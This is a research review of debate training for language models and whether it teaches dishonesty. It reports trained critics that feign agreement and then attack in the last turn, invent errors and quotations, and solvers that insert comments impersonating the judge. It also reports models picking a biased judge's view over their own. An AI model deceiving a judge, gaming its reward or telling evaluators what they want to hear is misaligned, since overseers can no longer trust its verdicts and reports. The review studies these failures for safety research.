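In an early attempt at debate training, Anthropic (2023) used reinforcement learning on 1,586 questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debates consisted only of opening statements because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

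Arnesen and colleagues did get an improvement. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate itself on QuALITY questions. In each debate, one side wrote two alternative speeches at every turn while the other side wrote one. Over two turns, this produced four versions of the debate. A fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo judged each version, and a speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side's answer across the versions containing it.

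Training then compared pairs of speeches that the same side had made at the same point. If the scores were C₀ and C₁, the model learned to prefer the first speech with probability

σ(7 × (C₀ − C₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one speech for a false answer leaves the judge 40% confident in that answer and another leaves the judge 20% confident. The target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Two speeches for a true answer that score 80% and 60% have the same target, so the formula rewards persuasion equally whether the answer is true or false. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, drawn equally from both sides of 1,252 questions, so about half of the pairs taught the model which of two arguments for a wrong answer was more convincing.

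On 433 test questions, the judge was still four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model before self-play. The trained model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which probably helped the true side more, since a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. But across all the versions tested, the judge chose the wrong answer in 23% of debates.

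For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a persuader with no opponent. It also had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The share of cases in which the judge accepted its answer rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The persuader used fewer quotations, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The persuader's methods also seemed to depend more on the judge than the debater's did. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under the judge used in training with win rates under GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The correlation was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the persuaders. An opponent therefore seems to change what a model learns from defending falsehoods. If such training does make models dishonest in other settings, it might affect the persuader more than the debater, even though both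 defended the same share of wrong answers.

There was less evidence that the debaters learned to expose lies. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates and 75% of the time after reading two persuaders' speeches side by side, with neither replying to the other. In a separate experiment, judging was as accurate for debates with one turn, where nobody could reply, as for debates with two. These results make it less likely that practice at catching lies offsets practice at telling them, at least for a model of this size.

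### Arguing for and against what a model believes

A model that defends a wrong answer in a debate may believe it is correct. When Arnesen and colleagues let their model choose a side before self-play began, it chose the correct answer 66% of the time. On the other questions, it had to argue against its own choice when assigned the correct side. Its choices are only a rough guide to what it believed, because the researchers had trained it to defend answers rather than choose them.

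Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured models' beliefs before having them debate. They put 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. They discarded any question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, without any training, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

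All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever debater argued for it, so the models may have been more persuasive because the judge already shared their beliefs.

A second test suggests that the models had no trouble arguing against their beliefs. GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own position, and rated the arguments against it as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues mention research in which practice made lying less demanding for people, but say it is unclear whether the same is true of language models.

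The models could also choose their side. When a prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. Without the description, it rarely abandoned its own. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers so that nobody has to lie, but a debater that expects a biased judge may still choose a false answer, as a careless speaker would.

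Carro and colleagues also found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in every pairing of models except one. Later experiments with critics suggest how training might exploit this advantage.

### A critic that agreed and then attacked

In 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic. The proposer solved a mathematics problem, the critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. The researchers did not assign either debater a false answer, but they rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution. Both debaters were versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions.

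The researchers describe the training as self-play and count both roles' speeches in each update. This suggests that the roles shared one set of weights, although they don't say so.

The study compared four kinds of training, with one run of each. In the first, the proposer earned reward for matching the known answer. In the second, it earned reward for convincing the judge, with no critic present. The other two were debates. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critic, and the critic replied again. The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both debates produced more accurate proposals than training to convince the judge without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the known answers.

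Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer debate, they became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debate, it first said the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers called this a "back-stab" strategy. Similar behaviour developed more slowly when Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge.

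The proposer could still improve because reinforcement learning compares its attempts with one another. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct and, after the critic's attacks, the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so on average correct attempts score 0.04 above it and wrong ones 0.04 below. Training still favours correct solutions, but the signal is much weaker than with a good judge.

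Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a better judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. But they had to limit the length of the critic's speeches, because in early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate.

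### An inverse character or a good strategy

The rules of the debate also explain why a critic seems friendly and then turns hostile, which looks like a Waluigi revealing himself. If the critic agrees at first, the proposer has no objection to answer, and if it attacks in its final turn, the proposer can't reply. The MATS researchers blamed the critic's last word and the lack of any reward for honesty. Carro and colleagues also found that second speakers had an advantage, which supports this explanation.

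The experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides stronger evidence for the role of incentives. In one version, they weakened the judge and told both the solver and the critic to mislead it. At first, the solver gave wrong answers and sometimes revealed its instructions, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems, but the critic kept inventing errors because the judge still believed them.

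The solver and critic shared their weights, and both had instructions to mislead. Each role still learned the behavior that won it debates, so the solver became accurate and the critic remained dishonest. The solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without those instructions. The critic's dishonesty therefore did not take over the whole network. This is a weak test of leakage, though, because training rewarded the solver for correct answers throughout and could have corrected any harm as it appeared.

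Incentives explain why training favoured the critic's behaviour, but not what the network learned. It might have learned a narrow rule about how to speak as a critic, or it might have become more inclined to play a deceitful character in general. The two possibilities lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | If the critic learned a narrow strategy | If an inverse character is involved |
|---|---|---|
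| Retrain with both players making their final statements at the same time | The critic no longer agrees first and attacks later | The critic still does so in some debates |
| Retrain with the critic in separate weights, which never learn to propose true answers | The critic learns false attacks as quickly as before | It learns them more slowly |
| Ask the trained model to review correct work outside debate | It reviews the work fairly | It invents faults |
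| Give the trained model a reason to lie about something unrelated | It lies as often as before training | It lies more often |

The last experiment would be the most informative, because a habit of harsh criticism could spread to ordinary reviews without the model becoming deceitful in other ways. The first experiment would also test simultaneous final statements, a possible remedy suggested by the MATS researchers. They also suggested penalising the critic whenever the proposer shows that an attack is spurious, but suspected that such fixes might only lead to subtler failures.

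### Whether the critic needs training

A developer could avoid rewarding dishonest attacks by prompting the critic instead of training it. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied whether a stronger critic makes the proposer more accurate. The group used best-of-N sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, as a substitute for training.

For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer version of the debate, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. That version took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost around $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge read the debate about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

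The calculation works backwards from these estimates. It first simulates a critic that draws m critiques of a solution and uses the most damaging one. This gives each solution an expected score. It then simulates a proposer that draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest expected score. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of submitting the one with rank r is

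(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the proposer submits the top solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Changing m and n separates the effect of a stronger critic from that of a stronger proposer.

A stronger critic can push the proposer toward correct solutions or wrong ones, depending on whether the judge believes false critiques. Suppose the judge scores a correct solution 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5, depending on which of three critiques it reads, and a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1, where the 0.1 follows a critique that found a real error. Both solutions average 0.6, so an average critic gives the proposer no reason to prefer the correct one. The strongest critic picks the most damaging critique of each, which lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.1, and the correct solution wins. But if the judge also believed a false critique that lowered the correct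 solution's score to 0.05, the strongest critic would make the wrong solution win.

Arcadia Alignment tested three debater models on 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 answered them correctly at most 60% of the time. Choosing among the proposer's solutions with a critic involved was generally more accurate than choosing by the judge's opinion of the solution alone. Strengthening the critic did not significantly improve accuracy further. The pattern was similar on another 30 questions chosen at random.

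Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive, because the method could have missed small gains and the questions may have been too easy. The average also hid differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, where it could sometimes find an input that broke the program. A stronger critic made results worse on one question, where even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input.

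In one of the successful critiques, the critic reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The critic said that the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach either end and four more on average to reach the other. Training on this debate would have rewarded a false statement because it supported a true conclusion. Such rewards could make a model careless about what it says if they were repeated often enough.

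If an untrained critic is good enough, a developer can avoid rewarding a model for false attacks, and premise 3 of the leakage argument no longer applies. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training a solver against a frozen critic worked no better than training it without a critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Both results could be correct, because sampling handles each question separately, whereas a solver in training can learn over many debates which errors a frozen critic tends to miss.

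Training the critic had clear benefits in the main experiment. With debate, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, while without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. A solver trained on the known answers reached 77.3%. Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. This did not happen in the debates. Ordinary training against a judge can therefore teach dishonesty too, so a fair test of debate has to compare debate with ordinary training.

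However, debate may move some dishonesty from the solver to the critic. With the standard judge, the critic mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem, but with the weakened judge it routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The solver and critic shared weights, so the model that people would later use had practised making things up as well as arguing a case.

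Giving the critic its own weights would avoid this, though Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed. A developer could then discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. Another option is to let the critic agree with the solver. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tested such debates without training and found that one speech from the critic worked as well as a longer exchange. Training such a critic to be honest may be slow, however. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not that favoured the solver, it improved only slowly. It did learn to recognise whether a solution was correct when they rewarded it for that alone.

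### The missing test of honesty outside debate

Only the experiments that trained debaters could show whether dishonesty spreads from debate to a model's other behavior. Arcadia Alignment sampled critiques without training the model, so the weights stayed the same no matter how many deceptive critiques it selected.

| Study | Training | Shared weights | Sides | Honesty outside debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
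| Khan and co-authors | None | No weights trained | Assigned | Cannot show leakage |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Preference training on both sides | Yes | Assigned, half of them false | No test reported |
| Carro and colleagues | None | No weights trained | Some chosen, some assigned | Cannot show leakage |
| MATS researchers | Reinforcement learning for proposer and critic | Apparently | Free choice of answer, but the critic gains only from rejection | Left to future work |
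| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for solver and critic | Yes | Free choice of answer, but the critic gains only from rejection | Left to future work |
| Arcadia Alignment | None | No weights trained | Free choice of answer, but the critic must attack it | Cannot show leakage |

No published study appears to have tested debate-trained models for dishonesty in other settings. The leakage claim is the central prediction of the argument about shared weights, and it is therefore untested.

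When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on known answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained it to convince a judge, the difference was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Methods of persuasion may therefore carry over easily to new questions. This suggests that the possibility of them carrying over to ordinary conversation deserves attention. But that would be a much larger step, because the result covers only new problems with the same judge.

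A first test could use an existing training method. Arnesen and colleagues published their code, so another team could train the same debater and single persuader, then test both, along with the model from before self-play, on ordinary questions and on requests to check earlier work.

The full experiment proposed earlier, which includes a model trained only on the honest side, would also be affordable with models of this size. The MATS researchers estimated that a run of 100 training steps cost about $250. At that price, four runs of each of the experiment's three kinds of training would cost about $3,000, plus the extra debates that the honest-only model needs.
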